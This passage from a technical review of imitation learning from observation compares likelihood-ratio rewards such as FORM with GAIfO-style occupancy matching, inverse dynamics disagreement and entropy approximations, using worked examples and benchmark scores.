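Here H(xₜ₊₁|xₜ) is the entropy of the next observation once the current one is known. Chang and colleagues then assume that the dynamics are deterministic and invertible, so that each action has one outcome and each outcome reveals its action. The second property is also called *injective dynamics*. Under these assumptions, they replace the entropy of the next observation with the entropy of the action:

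H(xₜ₊₁|xₜ) ≈ H(aₜ|xₜ)

For discrete states, the two sides are exactly equal. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, prove this by writing the joint entropy of the action and the next state in two ways. Rearranged, their identity is:

H(x′|x) = H(a|x) + H(x′|x,a) − H(a|x,x′)

The term H(x′|x,a) is the randomness of the environment, which is zero if the dynamics are deterministic. The term H(a|x,x′) is the uncertainty about which action produced a transition, which is zero if the dynamics are injective. When both terms are zero, only the entropy of the action is left.

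When several actions have the same outcome, action entropy overstates how varied the outcomes are. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with two actions that lead to the same state, so that choosing evenly among all the actions favours that state over the others. The same redundancy can distort imitation. Suppose the expert shows heads 60% of the time, and the imitator lays its coin by pressing one of three buttons, two of which show heads. If the imitator maximises the likelihood reward plus the entropy of its actions, it presses each button in proportion to the probability of the resulting face, 0.6 : 0.6 : 0.4, and shows heads 75% of the time. If two buttons show tails instead, it shows heads only 43% of the time, so the expert's less common choice becomes the imitator's more common one. A real gripper has many redundant actions, since squeezing a block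 harder often changes nothing on film.

### What the approximation sign leaves out

For continuous states, the two entropies can differ even when the dynamics are deterministic and invertible. Take a state and an action that are each a single number. A small range of actions, da, leads to a small range of next states, dx′, and the two ranges must contain the same probability:

p_I(x′|x) |dx′| = π(a|x) |da|

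Dividing by |dx′|, taking logarithms, averaging over the policy's actions and flipping the sign gives the exact relation:

H(x′|x) = H(a|x) + E_π[ log |dx′/da| ]

The additional term measures how strongly the dynamics stretch or squeeze the actions. With several dimensions, the derivative becomes a *Jacobian*, a matrix of the derivatives of every state variable with respect to every action. Many robots have more state variables than actions. For example, Hopper has 11 observed numbers and three actions, so its possible next states from any one state form a three-dimensional surface. The term then measures how much the dynamics stretch volumes on that surface.

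Chang and colleagues derive the additional term in an appendix, and argue that it is constant, and so safe to ignore, if the dynamics are roughly linear over the actions the policy takes. Linearity makes the term the same for every action *in a given state*, but the term can still differ between states. It is safe to ignore only if it does not depend on anything the policy does, and the policy determines which states the imitator visits.

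Suppose one unit of command moves an empty arm by 1 cm but an arm holding a heavy block by only 0.1 cm. The dynamics are linear in both cases, yet the omitted term is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 lower for the loaded arm. An imitator that behaves exactly like the expert should score zero on average in both situations. Without the term, it scores 2.3 more per step while holding the block, so it is rewarded for picking the block up and continuing to hold it. In general, the approximation rewards the imitator for reaching states where its commands have little effect. The Bayes formula of Boborzi and colleagues avoids this error because it includes the dynamics, but it requires a good model of them.

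The experiments also gave the entropy less weight than the derivation does. Chang and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.1, but the divergence requires 1. In the coin game, an imitator trained with a coefficient of 0.1 would show heads 98% of the time. If the expert's variation followed a bell curve, the imitator's curve would be about a third as wide. Chang and colleagues did obtain good task scores at this setting, but those scores are therefore weak evidence that the method matches the expert's distribution.

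### An exploration bonus

Escontrela and colleagues derive the entropy part for video models, but then replace it with one of two exploration bonuses, neither of which estimates −log p_I. Random network distillation trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the trained network's error, which is large on unfamiliar observations. Plan2Explore rewards disagreement among several models of the dynamics.

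A bonus can still help the imitator search, and in their tests behaviour collapsed without one. They point out that a dense reward like log p_D can trap an agent early in a poor solution, which is a problem of search, not of matching distributions. But even with the bonus, some of their simulated arms rarely moved until the video model was trained on every fourth frame.

Lee and colleagues describe another weakness of bonuses based on prediction error. These bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience, and in a deterministic environment they vanish once the prediction model is perfect. Both faces of the coin soon become familiar, so the bonus fades and the imitator goes back to always showing heads. But the entropy part stays at 0.673 per coin at 60:40, however many coins the imitator has laid.

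Other exploration bonuses persist but reward the wrong thing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At startup, the agent can either inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ring, or switch on a display of random digits and colours generated by a rule it already knows. If the agent is rewarded for surprising observations, switching on the display is always the better choice. By contrast, the paper proves that when there are finitely many possible environments, total undiscounted information gain rises with every strict improvement in exploration. Rewards described as encouraging exploration can therefore have quite different optimal behaviours.

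The surprise reward differs from −log p_I because it measures surprise given the action. When the imitator chooses which face to show, its action fully determines the outcome, so the surprise is zero even if the imitator varies its choices exactly as the expert does. A self-model is not conditioned on the action, so it captures this variation.

### What if the expert's variation is only error?

All of this assumes that the expert's variation is worth copying, which may not be true. A person laying bricks wobbles a little differently each time, and we wouldn't want a robot to copy the wobble. If the expert means to show heads every time but fumbles 40% of the coins, an imitator that always shows heads matches the expert's intention better than one that reproduces the fumbles. On this view, dropping the entropy removes the expert's mistakes.

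Kim and colleagues report results that support the objection. Their method, which uses recorded actions, supplements the action entropy with a term that encourages a wider variety of states. When they reduced that term almost to nothing, the imitator scored 5,697 on a simulated running cheetah, compared with 4,511 with the term at its usual weight and 4,142 for the expert. They attribute such gains to the imitator concentrating on the expert's most probable trajectories. The imitator also resembled the expert less, as the divergence between their choices of action, measured as a fraction of a random policy's divergence, rose from 0.17 to 0.32. A four-legged robot, however, scored slightly lower with the term reduced. Someone who wants a fast cheetah rather than a faithful copy of the expert might still reasonably prefer the higher-scoring imitator.

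The maximum-entropy formula gives the objection a theoretical basis too, because under it the likeliest trajectory is also the one with the highest return.

An expert's errors are rarely spread evenly over a task. Suppose the expert's hand wanders by 1 mm while waiting and by 5 mm while placing a block. The peak of the log-density is then lower during placement by ln 5 ≈ 1.6 for each dimension of movement. If an imitator that maximises likelihood places blocks, it does so more steadily than the expert, but it has an incentive to wait instead. The most likely path may therefore avoid the difficult part of the task, even when all the variation in the expert's behaviour is error.

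The expert may also vary on purpose. If the coins are moves in a guessing game, an opponent will soon beat a player who always shows heads. Or the variation may have a cause that the film does not show. Suppose a customer asks for heads 60% of the time, and the expert always complies. An imitator that cannot hear the customer is right 60% of the time if it always shows heads, but only 52% of the time if it chooses at random with the expert's frequencies. Both strategies perform poorly, and the remedy is to record the customer's requests.

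A similar problem arises when language models train on their own answers without knowing which are correct. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards answers according to how common they are, and notes that this can work against correct reasoning that appears only rarely. It therefore adds a bonus for rare answers with low uncertainty, to try to separate useful variation from noise.

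Whether the most likely behaviour is better than the expert's depends on why the expert varies. We cannot tell this from the films alone, because a clumsy expert, a cunning one and an obliging one could all show heads 60% of the time.

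## Matching what happens next versus matching which states are visited

The likelihood-ratio reward compares what the expert and the imitator do *next*, given the same earlier observations. Most other methods for imitation from observation compare *occupancy*, which is how often an agent visits each state, or each pair of successive states, over an episode. The choice would hardly matter with unlimited data and perfect models, but with real data the two kinds of reward can respond very differently to the same mistake, or to an irrelevant detail such as the colour of a wall.

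### How the two targets are related

A transition probability, p(x′|x), gives the chance of x′ once the agent is at x. Occupancy also depends on how often the agent gets to x. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in the workshop version of *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, define the occupancy of a pair of successive states as

ρ(x,x′) = p(x′|x) × Σₜ γᵗ P(xₜ = x)

The sum is ρ(x), the occupancy of the single state x, with later visits weighted less. Multiplying by 1−γ turns either occupancy into a probability distribution.

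If the two agents start from the same distribution of states and have the same transition probabilities, they also have the same occupancy. The probability of being at x′ at step t+1 is the sum of P(xₜ = x) p(x′|x) over all x, so if their state distributions agree at one step, they agree at the next. Since they agree at step 0, they agree at every step of the episode.

The converse also holds for pairs, because dividing ρ(x,x′) by ρ(x) gives the transition probability at every state the agent visits. It does not hold for single states. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give the example of an expert that moves clockwise around a circle and an imitator that moves anticlockwise. Both spend the same amount of time at each point, but they never make the same transition. For this reason, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019)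 does not call state matching an imitation algorithm. The problem is less serious if the observations include velocities.

Matching pairs of consecutive states can also miss differences between sequences. The imitator that lays coins in the fixed order heads, heads, heads, tails, tails matches the state occupancy of the 60:40 expert exactly. Its divergence from the expert is only 0.014 in pair occupancy, but 0.673 per coin over whole sequences. Using a longer history fixes this, as it does for one-step effect models.

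For occupancies scaled to sum to one, the KL divergence between pairs splits into two parts:

KL(ρ_I(x,x′)‖ρ_D(x,x′)) = KL(ρ_I(x)‖ρ_D(x)) + E_I[ KL(p_I(x′|x)‖p_D(x′|x)) ]

Sequence matching with one-step models minimises the part on the right, apart from scale and discounting. Matching pair occupancy also penalises being in the wrong states.

Suppose that at each of 100 steps the expert has a 0.1% chance of dropping its block and the imitator a 1% chance, and that a dropped block stays on the floor. Ignoring discounting, the expert's block spends about 5% of the time on the floor and the imitator's 37%. The likelihood-ratio reward gives the imitator ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ −2.3 once, when the block drops. A reward based on state occupancy gives it about −2.0 at every step the block lies there. A small error in transitions can therefore become a large error in occupancy, and an occupancy reward keeps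 penalising the consequences after the mistake.

### What GAIfO's discriminator estimates

Torabi, Warnell and Stone's generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO) starts from an inverse reinforcement learning problem in which the cost (a negative reward) depends only on state transitions, because the demonstrations contain no actions. One step finds a cost that is low for the expert and high for other policies, and another trains a policy to minimise that cost. Torabi and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the same transition occupancy as one trained directly to reduce a measure of the difference between its occupancy and the expert's. The measure depends on how the first step penalises complicated costs, and one choice of penalty leads to adversarial training of a discriminator and an imitator.

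During training, the discriminator receives pairs of successive states from the films and from the imitator's practice, and estimates the probability c that each pair came from the expert. If it sees equal numbers of both, the best possible estimate is

c(x,x′) = ρ_D(x,x′) / (ρ_D(x,x′) + ρ_I(x,x′))

Rearranging gives log c − log(1−c) = log ρ_D(x,x′) − log ρ_I(x,x′). If a pair is four times as common in the films as in practice, then c = 0.8 and the log-ratio is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. So a good classifier gives the log-ratio without a model of either distribution. Arenz and Neumann note that estimating the ratio is easier than estimating the densities, because the densities determine their ratio but not vice versa.

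Since the occupancy of a pair is a state occupancy times a transition probability, the ideal discriminator's log-ratio is

[ log p_D(xₜ|xₜ₋₁) − log p_I(xₜ|xₜ₋₁) ] + [ log p_D(xₜ₋₁) − log p_I(xₜ₋₁) ]

Here p_D(xₜ₋₁) and p_I(xₜ₋₁) are the scaled state occupancies. The left bracket is the likelihood-ratio reward with one-step models. The right bracket is the logarithm of p_D(xₜ₋₁)/p_I(xₜ₋₁), which Jaegle and colleagues blame for making adversarial imitation sensitive to irrelevant details.

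### The colour of the wall

Suppose the films come from a laboratory with white walls, and the imitator practises in one with green walls. No film shows a green wall, so for every frame of practice p_D(xₜ₋₁) is close to zero and its logarithm is very negative, however well the arm stacks blocks. In FORM, the wall affects the reward only through how well each effect model predicts it. The wall's colour doesn't change between frames, so both models should predict it almost perfectly and its contributions should cancel.

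Wall colour does harm because of how a classifier learns. Once the discriminator can identify the imitator from wall colour with near certainty, its error is almost zero, and further training teaches it little about blocks. By contrast, if green walls were rare in the films but not absent, and the arm could not repaint them, an exact log-ratio would include the same penalty at every step. In episodes of fixed length, a constant penalty does not change which actions are best.

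*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes how the problem grows during training. At first, the discriminator can recognise the imitator by its clumsy movements or by the wall. As the imitator improves, its movements become harder to distinguish from the expert's, so the discriminator relies more on the wall. The reward is therefore least informative once the imitator has become good. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) notes that such misleading correlations are common when researchers pool demonstrations from several sources.

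FORM's formula does not guarantee protection either. If the expert's data contain no green walls, the probability of the next frame *given* a green wall is zero divided by zero. The network still returns a number, but its usefulness depends on what the network has learned. The network could learn that walls keep their colour or that walls are white. Both rules fit the films equally well, but only the first carries over to the new laboratory.

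### Occupancy as a fixed reward

Matching occupancy does not require a discriminator. Kim and colleagues, who use recorded actions, estimate the density of the expert's state-action pairs and split the divergence in the familiar way:

−KL(ρ_I‖ρ_D) = E_I[ log ρ_D(x,a) ] + H(ρ_I)

The reward log ρ_D(x,a) is fixed before the imitator starts. H(ρ_I) is the entropy of the imitator's occupancy, which measures how widely it spreads its time over states and actions. This differs from the entropy of its sequences, because an imitator that repeats one long, varied routine in every episode of a deterministic world has zero sequence entropy but may have high occupancy entropy.

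Kim and colleagues replace occupancy entropy, which is hard to compute, with a lower bound. The bound combines the entropy of the imitator's actions with the mutual information between successive states, which measures how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about the next. Together, the two terms encourage the imitator to seek states where its behaviour is still predictable and to vary its actions there.

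With one demonstration per task, the method scored 5,305 on a simulated humanoid, close to the expert's 5,417 and far above behavioural cloning (353) and generative adversarial imitation (204). This version used an *energy-based* model, which learns the log-density only up to a constant. Kim and colleagues also tried an *autoregressive* model, which predicts each coordinate from the ones before it. It scored 6,088 on the humanoid but only 555 on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the energy-based version scored 4,293. The autoregressive density had false peaks on Ant, and the imitator settled on them. A fixed reward avoids the instability of adversarial training, but no later step corrects its errors.

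The experiments also depart from the theory. The bound gives the mutual-information term a weight of about 1, but Kim and colleagues used 0.005. Raising the weight to 0.1 cut the simulated cheetah's score from 4,511 to 103. They computed the term with a fixed formula rather than a learned one, which may partly explain the drop. Either way, the good scores are better evidence that expert density is a useful reward than that the imitator matched the expert's occupancy.

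### A reward that survives training

The likelihood-ratio reward and GAIfO's discriminator both become uninformative once the imitator matches the expert. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) try to learn a reward that remains useful afterwards. They match only state occupancy, seeking a reward r(x) under which an imitator trained from scratch to maximise reward plus action entropy would visit the expert's states.

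Their algorithm trains an imitator on the current reward, estimates the ratio ρ_D(x)/ρ_I(x) in the states it visits, and then adjusts the reward. For KL(ρ_D‖ρ_I), the gradient is

∇KL = −(1/αT) × cov( Σₜ ρ_D(xₜ)/ρ_I(xₜ), Σₜ ∇r(xₜ) )

The gradients are with respect to the reward's parameters, and the covariance is over the imitator's trajectories. α is the weight on action entropy, and T is the episode length. Suppose one parameter sets the reward for having the red block on top. If trajectories with red on top tend to pass through states that the imitator visits too rarely, the covariance is positive, and gradient descent raises that parameter.

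Ni and colleagues learned rewards from a single expert trajectory and trained new agents on them, which earned 82% of the expert's return on Ant and between 88% and 102% on three other robots. A harder test used recordings of a healthy ant to train an ant with two disabled legs. The disabled ant scored 141.1 with the *f-IRL* reward and 315.5 with the true reward. A policy copied directly from the healthy ant by adversarial imitation scored −29.9. Maximum-entropy IRL did slightly better than *f-IRL*, at 145.5, so the benefit seems to come from having a lasting reward rather than from matching state occupancy.

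Chang and colleagues compared *f-IRL* with their own reward, the log-likelihood of expert transitions plus action entropy. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, their imitators scored between 4,066 and 4,254 after a million steps, depending on the number of demonstrations. The three versions of *f-IRL* scored between 1,369 and 2,063, and the expert scored 4,370. The methods were much closer on Hopper. The Walker2d gap is probably due at least partly to learning speed, because Ni and colleagues' own *f-IRL* imitators reached about 90% of the expert's return there with one trajectory. An *f-IRL* imitator has to keep adapting to a changing reward, while Chang and colleagues finish the reward before training the imitator.

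### How FORM works in practice

Jaegle and colleagues use the same design for both of FORM's effect models. A small neural network takes the current observation and outputs a mixture of four Gaussian distributions over the next one. The mixture lets the model represent a few distinct possibilities, such as reaching for the red block or the blue one.

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the expert's effect model to the recordings by maximum likelihood, for two million updates, and freeze it.
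2. Let the imitator act, and store its experience in a replay buffer.
3. Draw a batch from the buffer and give each transition the reward log p_D(xₜ|xₜ₋₁) − log p_I(xₜ|xₜ₋₁), using the current self-model for p_I.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Update the self-model to make the imitator's transitions in the batch more likely, and return to step 2.

The expert's model has to make sensible predictions on observations unlike those in the recordings, and Jaegle and colleagues found that moderate regularisation was important for this. They penalise large network weights, train the models partly on their own predictions, and have them predict up to five steps ahead, although the reward uses only the next step. On Humanoid Run, the imitator scored 266 when the models learned to predict one step ahead, 646 with up to three steps and 616 with up to five.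 On Quadruped Run, the number of steps made almost no difference.

They also rescale every observed quantity to a similar range. Without this step, a poor imitator can look successful. In Cheetah Run, for example, the quantity with the largest values is forward speed, which is almost the same as the task's reward. An agent that copied only forward speed, or made every quantity larger, would score well without imitating the expert's gait.

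### Thirteen control tasks

Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. Each method received 1,000 expert episodes of 1,000 steps, and each score is an average over three training runs. They compared FORM with plain GAIfO and with GAIfO plus a *gradient penalty*, which stops the discriminator's output from changing too steeply between expert and imitator data.

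Their main comparison gave the discriminator a single observation, so it estimated the ratio of state occupancies, not pair occupancies. An appendix reports the version with two successive observations. The table shows a selection of the tasks:

| Task | Expert | FORM | GAIfO | GAIfO with penalty | GAIfO with penalty, two observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Walk | 809.5 | 783.0 | 1.2 | 798.4 | 792.0 |
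| Humanoid Stand | 905.9 | 704.6 | 4.9 | 856.2 | 697.4 |
| Cheetah Run | 930.5 | 827.9 | 607.6 | 921.3 | 920.4 |
| Hopper Stand | 965.8 | 815.7 | 400.0 | 748.5 | 947.7 |
| Hopper Hop | 711.5 | 636.2 | 689.2 | 694.4 | 708.9 |
| Reacher Hard | 981.3 | 957.3 | 818.7 | 783.7 | 837.4 |
| Quadruped Walk | 972.4 | 963.6 | 672.6 | 963.6 | 966.2 |

Plain GAIfO failed completely on the humanoid, but with the penalty it almost matched the expert in walking. FORM scored higher than the one-observation version of GAIfO with the penalty on four of the 13 tasks, lower on eight and the same on one. Many of the differences are tiny, but FORM fell further behind on Cheetah Run and Humanoid Stand. The two-observation version clearly beat FORM on both Hopper tasks. It is fair to call FORM competitive here, but not better.

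Without the penalty, a second observation often made GAIfO worse. Its score on Cheetah Run fell from 608 to 5.5, and on Quadruped Run from 953 to 168. This fits the view that extra inputs give a discriminator more ways to overfit. Scores also varied a lot between runs. Plain GAIfO's 608 on Cheetah Run is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 430, which suggests that at least one of them failed.

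The Control Suite scores cannot be compared with those of Kim, Ni or Chang and their colleagues, who used similar-looking robots from OpenAI Gym. Gym episodes start from nearly the same posture, and some end when the robot falls, so an imitator whose reward is always positive can score well just by staying upright. The Control Suite varies the starting posture widely and fixes the episode length, which makes it a better test of imitation. However, the experiments used a million steps of expert data per task, so they do not test how well FORM works when demonstrations are scarce.

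### A test with irrelevant features

FORM's clearest advantage appeared when Jaegle and colleagues added irrelevant binary digits to the observations. They gave each expert episode a pattern of 8 or 16 digits, drawn from a fixed pool and unchanged throughout the episode. The imitator's could be any pattern. As they shrank the pool from 1,000 patterns to 1, the expert's patterns became less representative of what the imitator would see.

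Eight binary digits allow 256 patterns, so a pool of ten covers at most 4% of them. FORM maintained its performance as the pool shrank to ten, but by then the performance of GAIfO with the penalty had dropped significantly. With 16 digits there are 65,536 patterns, and GAIfO degraded even with a pool of 100. FORM still did well on most tasks, with the exception of Humanoid Stand. Limiting how much information the discriminator could use from each observation did not solve the problem either.

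The GAIfO discriminator in this test saw one observation at a time, so its log-ratio contained only the state factor that Jaegle and colleagues blame. The result is therefore good evidence that matching state occupancy is fragile, but weaker evidence about a well-regularised discriminator of transitions.

A frozen pattern is also the easiest kind of distraction for FORM, because a model can predict it perfectly by copying. The models' smallest allowed standard deviation is 0.0001, so each digit copied exactly can add up to 8.3 to a log-density, or 66 for eight digits. If the expert's model copies an unfamiliar pattern slightly less well than the self-model does, these contributions don't fully cancel, and the difference could easily exceed the task-related part of the reward. But this error is much the same whatever the robot does, so it need not change which actions score best. In one Walker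 Run example, the imitator still learned to run even though the expert's model predicted an unfamiliar pattern imperfectly.

A flickering lamp would be harder to handle. If it flickers the same way in both laboratories, its contributions cancel on average but make the reward noisier. If it flickers differently, the expert's model will keep assigning low probability to the imitator's observations. If the pool contains only one pattern, a model that copies the current digits and one that always predicts the same digits fit the recordings equally well.

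### Is FORM adversarial?

Jaegle and colleagues credit FORM's robustness partly to its not being adversarial, although its self-model and its policy pull against each other during training. Lee and colleagues had already proved that, for state occupancy, minimising the divergence and playing the zero-sum game are the same problem. If p* is the target distribution and q is a density model flexible enough to represent the imitator's states, then

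max_π E_π[ log p* − log ρ_π ] = max_π min_q E_π[ log p* − log q ]

The right-hand side is smallest when q best fits the imitator's data. The same holds for transitions, where q is FORM's self-model, so FORM does play a zero-sum game.

But FORM's game is less adversarial than GAIfO's. GAIfO's discriminator trains on both the expert's and the imitator's data, so it can use any difference to tell them apart, even the colour of a wall. FORM's self-model trains only on the imitator's data, and the expert's half of the reward stays fixed. That seems to explain FORM's robustness better than the absence of an adversary does. Kim and colleagues' method, by contrast, has no adversary, because even if the formula for its entropy bound were learned, the formula and the policy would both be adjusted to raise the same objective.

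A broader comparison gives some support to avoiding discriminators. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in the same experimental setup, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

### Later methods

Burnwal and colleagues mainly criticize FORM for being slower, because the expert model must be trained separately before imitation can begin. Jaegle and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which is greatest when engineers are still choosing among expert models. Once they have a good one, they can reuse it for any number of imitators.

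Both targets remain in use. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) keeps the discriminator but has the imitator plan ahead, and proves that the ideal reward is again the log-ratio of transition occupancies. *SR-Reward* (2025) builds a reward from an estimate of the expert's occupancy, as Kim and colleagues did, and also needs recorded actions. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* describes IOSTOM, a 2025 method that learns from a fixed set of recordings without further practice and matches transition occupancies without first training a discriminator. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* targets the expert's transition probabilities, as FORM does, but compares them using optimal transport. Its reward depends on how the agent moves between states, so it can distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise motion.

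Optimal transport also handles the green wall problem differently. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, once imitation means matching occupancy, the main decision is how to measure the mismatch. A log-ratio becomes infinite when the expert's and the imitator's observations do not overlap, whereas a transport cost still measures how far apart they are. A green wall adds a finite amount to the transport cost, and a misplaced block can add more. But someone has to decide how much each difference should count, which requires knowing in advance that the blocks matter and the wall does not.

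## What is lost when actions are hidden and outcomes are random

Different actions sometimes produce the same state sequence, so an imitator can reproduce every sequence it observes and still act differently from the expert, however many demonstrations it has. An effect model also mixes the expert's choices with chance, so a reward based on it can penalise a good choice merely because its outcome is hard to predict, though an accurate self-model removes that penalty.

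### Which action caused this transition?

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out exactly how much an imitator loses by matching transitions instead of actions. They start from the inverse dynamics, ρ(a|x,x′), which depend on the agent's policy whenever several actions could have produced the same transition. *Inverse dynamics disagreement* is the KL divergence between the imitator's inverse dynamics and the expert's, averaged over the imitator's transitions. The theorem is that, if both agents have the same environment dynamics,

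KL(ρ_I(x,a)‖ρ_D(x,a)) − KL(ρ_I(x,x′)‖ρ_D(x,x′)) = inverse dynamics disagreement

To prove it, take the divergence over triples (x,a,x′) and split it in two ways with the chain rule. Taking the state and action first gives

KL(ρ_I(x,a,x′)‖ρ_D(x,a,x′)) = KL(ρ_I(x,a)‖ρ_D(x,a)) + 0

The zero is the divergence between the two agents' dynamics, which are the same. Taking the two states first gives

KL(ρ_I(x,a,x′)‖ρ_D(x,a,x′)) = KL(ρ_I(x,x′)‖ρ_D(x,x′)) + E_I[ KL(ρ_I(a|x,x′)‖ρ_D(a|x,x′)) ]

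Both right-hand sides equal the same quantity, and subtracting one from the other gives the theorem. Since the disagreement is never negative, an imitator that matches the expert's state-action pairs also matches its transitions, but the reverse need not hold. The same argument applies to whole episodes, so sequence matching has the same gap.

If the dynamics are injective, only one action can lead from x to x′. The inverse dynamics then give that action a probability of 1 under any policy, so the disagreement is zero and matching transitions is as good as matching actions.

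### A gentle grip and a hard grip

Suppose a gripper can hold a block gently or squeeze it ten times as hard, and the footage looks the same either way. The expert is gentle 95% of the time, while the imitator chooses each grip half the time. Their state transitions match, so the divergence between their transition distributions is zero. The divergence between their action choices is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83, and all of it is inverse dynamics disagreement.

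No reward computed from the footage can have a higher average for the gentle grip than for the hard one. The average of any such reward r is Σ_X p_I(X) r(X), which depends on the policy only through p_I(X), and both grips give the same p_I(X). This applies to the likelihood reward, the likelihood-ratio reward, and rewards from a discriminator or optimal transport. A million films would give a very precise estimate of p_D(X), but an expert who always squeezed hard would have the same p_D(X). An engineer can add a penalty for force, but that preference comes from the engineer rather than the films.

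Footage counts as identical only if it matches through the end of the episode. If a hard squeeze leaves a dent that shows up ten frames later, the expert's films will contain few dents, and a reward for matching those films will penalize the squeeze.

### Guessing the hidden action

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement without seeing the expert's actions. They proved that once the imitator's state transitions match the expert's, the disagreement is at most a constant minus the entropy of the imitator's state-action occupancy. Their method therefore adds that entropy to GAIfO's objective, expressed as the entropy of the policy plus the entropy of the states visited.

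To estimate the state entropy, Yang and colleagues use the mutual information between a state and the action and next state that follow it. The two are equal if the action and next state together reveal the previous state. They derive this equality from deterministic dynamics, but determinism alone does not guarantee it. If an arm pushes a block against a stop, the block ends in the same place wherever it started, so its final position does not reveal its starting point.

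The bound can also be smaller for the worse imitator. For the expert who is gentle 95% of the time, the constant is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00. An imitator that is always gentle has a bound of 3.00 and a true disagreement of 0.05. One that squeezes gently and hard equally often has a smaller bound, 2.30, but a larger disagreement, 0.83. If the expert never squeezes hard, the constant is infinite.

A better argument for choosing evenly assumes that, before watching, we consider a preference for hard grips exactly as plausible as one for gentle grips. The *expected* disagreement is then also a constant minus the entropy, so the even choice minimises it. Under that assumption, adding entropy is a sensible guess.

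Yang and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world that resembles the gripper. They gave the agent several equivalent ways to make each move, of which one cost 1 point and the others 5. Reaching the goal earned 100. The last column below is a calculation for comparison, for an agent that takes 14 steps and chooses evenly among the equivalent moves:

| Ways to make each move | Adversarial imitation with actions | GAIfO | Yang and colleagues | Even choice, 14 steps |
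|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 86 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 65.0 | 58 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 | 44 |
| 11 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 49.0 | 35 |

When there is only one way to make each move, the dynamics are injective and the methods perform equally well. As the number of ways grows, GAIfO falls further behind the method that uses actions, as the theorem predicts. The new method recovers part of the difference, but it cannot have learned from the expert state sequences which moves carried smaller penalties, because its objective treats equivalent moves alike. Its advantage over GAIfO must come from something else, such as shorter routes or more stable training.

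### Do ordinary robots have this problem?

On simulated robots, the new method's gains were much larger. It scored 3,301 on Hopper and 2,800 on Ant, while GAIfO scored 1,021 and −1,415. Adversarial imitation with recorded actions scored 3,250 and 5,509. Yang and colleagues took these results as evidence that reducing inverse dynamics disagreement matters.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, replied that these robots have almost no disagreement to reduce. The standard equation of motion for a robot is

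M(q) q̈ + C(q,q̇) q̇ + G(q) = u

where q is the joint positions, q̇ and q̈ are their velocities and accelerations, M is the robot's inertia, C covers forces that arise from its motion, G is gravity and u is the motor torques. If the state includes positions and velocities, two successive states determine the acceleration, and the equation then gives the torques. A transition therefore has essentially one possible action. Cheng and colleagues extend the result to dynamics with small, bounded randomness, provided the policies change smoothly from state to state.

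In one paper's tests, GAIfO did as well as adversarial imitation with actions. The scores were 3,252 and 3,230 on Hopper, 3,382 and 3,270 on a running cheetah, and 4,897 and 4,765 on a humanoid. The paper attributes earlier gaps between the two methods to unstable training and to details such as whether the networks' inputs were normalised.

Cheng and colleagues are probably right about Hopper, where a well-tuned GAIfO matched the method with actions. Yang and colleagues' gains there are more likely to have come from better exploration or more stable training than from better guesses about hidden actions. But Cheng and colleagues did not test Ant, where the gap had been largest. They also present their condition as weaker than injectivity, but Yang and colleagues use the same condition in their corollary, that each possible transition has only one action.

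The proof does not cover the gripper because the equation has no term for contact forces. When the gripper squeezes harder, the block pushes back harder, and nothing accelerates. Likewise, a robot standing on two feet can press them apart with more or less force without moving. The result is therefore much more reassuring for a leg swinging through the air than for a hand holding an egg.

### The ledge: when chance looks like a bad choice

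Even if every transition reveals its action, the likelihood reward can be higher for the wrong action. Suppose the expert stands on a ledge. With probability 0.9 it crosses into a windy region, where the next observation is one of 100 equally likely views. Otherwise it waits, and the view stays the same.

Each view after crossing has a probability of 0.9/100 under the expert's effect model, so crossing gives a likelihood reward of ln 0.009 ≈ −4.71, while waiting gives ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. An imitator that maximises this reward therefore waits, although the expert crosses nine times out of ten.

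When each outcome reveals its action, the average reward for an action is

log π_D(a|x) − H(x′|x,a)

The first term is the log-probability that the expert would choose the action, −0.105 for crossing. The entropy H(x′|x,a) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and for crossing it is ln 100 ≈ 4.61. The reward therefore penalizes unpredictable outcomes, even though the wind causes them. Crossing and waiting would tie if there were nine possible views instead of 100. With 100, the imitator prefers crossing only if the expert crosses more than 99% of the time.

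A longer episode can change the decision. Waiting for three steps reduces the total reward by 6.91, so a far-sighted imitator would cross if everything after the first view were perfectly predictable. But if the wind scatters the view again at every step, each step after crossing reduces the total by another 4.61, and the imitator never leaves the ledge.

Subtracting a correct self-model removes the penalty. An imitator that always crosses sees each view with probability 1/100, so its self-model's log-probability is −4.61. These are the averages for one decision:

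| Imitator | Likelihood reward | Self-model's log-probability | Likelihood-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |
| Always crosses | −4.71 | −4.61 | −0.105 |
| Crosses 90% of the time | −4.47 | −4.47 | 0 |

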